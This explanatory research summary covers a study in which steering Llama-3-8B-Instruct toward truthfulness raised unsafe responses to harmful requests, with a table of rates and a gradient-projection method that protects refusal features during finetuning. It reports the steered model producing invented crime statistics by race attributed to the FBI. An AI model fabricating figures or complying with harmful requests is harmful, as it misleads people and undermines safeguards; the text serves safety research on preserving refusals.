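Making a model more truthful might weaken its refusals of harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's internal activations associated with false answers and pushed the activations the opposite way. They then measured the model's accuracy on TruthfulQA and how often harmful requests in two safety tests led to unsafe responses.

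| Strength of the push towards truthfulness | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses (AdvBench) | Unsafe responses (StrongREJECT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unchanged model) | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At the strongest setting, accuracy rose by 11.7 percentage points, but the model gave unsafe responses to about three quarters of AdvBench's requests. At strength 2, the model kept most of its refusals, but accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

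Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to an overlap between the parts of the model that contribute to false answers and those that contribute to refusals. Two existing methods for making models more truthful that also change internal activations increased unsafe responses too, so the result is less likely to depend on one particular direction.

Ordinary factuality training differs from all of these methods. It rewards true responses and often limits how far the model can move from its starting point. The models trained by Tian, Wei and their colleagues might still refuse harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' general-ability tests don't include such requests, so their good results don't show whether models still refuse them.

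A less cautious answer can also look more truthful than it is. In an example from Mahmoud and colleagues, the original model refuses a question about race and crime, while the response labelled "truthful" gives crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six figures end in either 44.6 or 44.9, which is very unlikely in real statistics, so the model seems to have invented them.

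To protect refusals during later finetuning, Mahmoud and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate features linked to refusal from those linked to false answers. The refusal features define a set of directions, $S$, that training should leave alone. At each step, the method removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in those directions:

$$g^{\perp}=g-\Pi_S(g)$$

Here $\Pi_S(g)$ is the projection of the gradient onto $S$. Sun and colleagues' method for protecting reasoning uses a similar correction, but it removes the conflicting part of a safety update.

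The researchers tested the remedy by finetuning the same Llama model on common-sense questions. Ordinary LoRA finetuning raised the share of unsafe responses on AdvBench from 0.77% to 2.88%, while finetuning with the remedy lowered it to 0.58%. The model finetuned with the remedy averaged 75.1% on common-sense and language tests, compared with 76.4% for ordinary LoRA and 67.2% before finetuning. When a tenth of the training examples were harmful, unsafe responses rose to 55.2% with ordinary LoRA and to 4.0% with the remedy.

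Some of this advantage may come from extra data, because the researchers used 200 harmful prompts with their own method and two of the other safety methods, but not with ordinary LoRA. Truthfulness also changed little in the test. The protected model scored 36.5% on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, compared with 34.8% for the original. Their method can preserve refusals during ordinary finetuning, but a developer would still have to test it alongside training that makes a model much more truthful.
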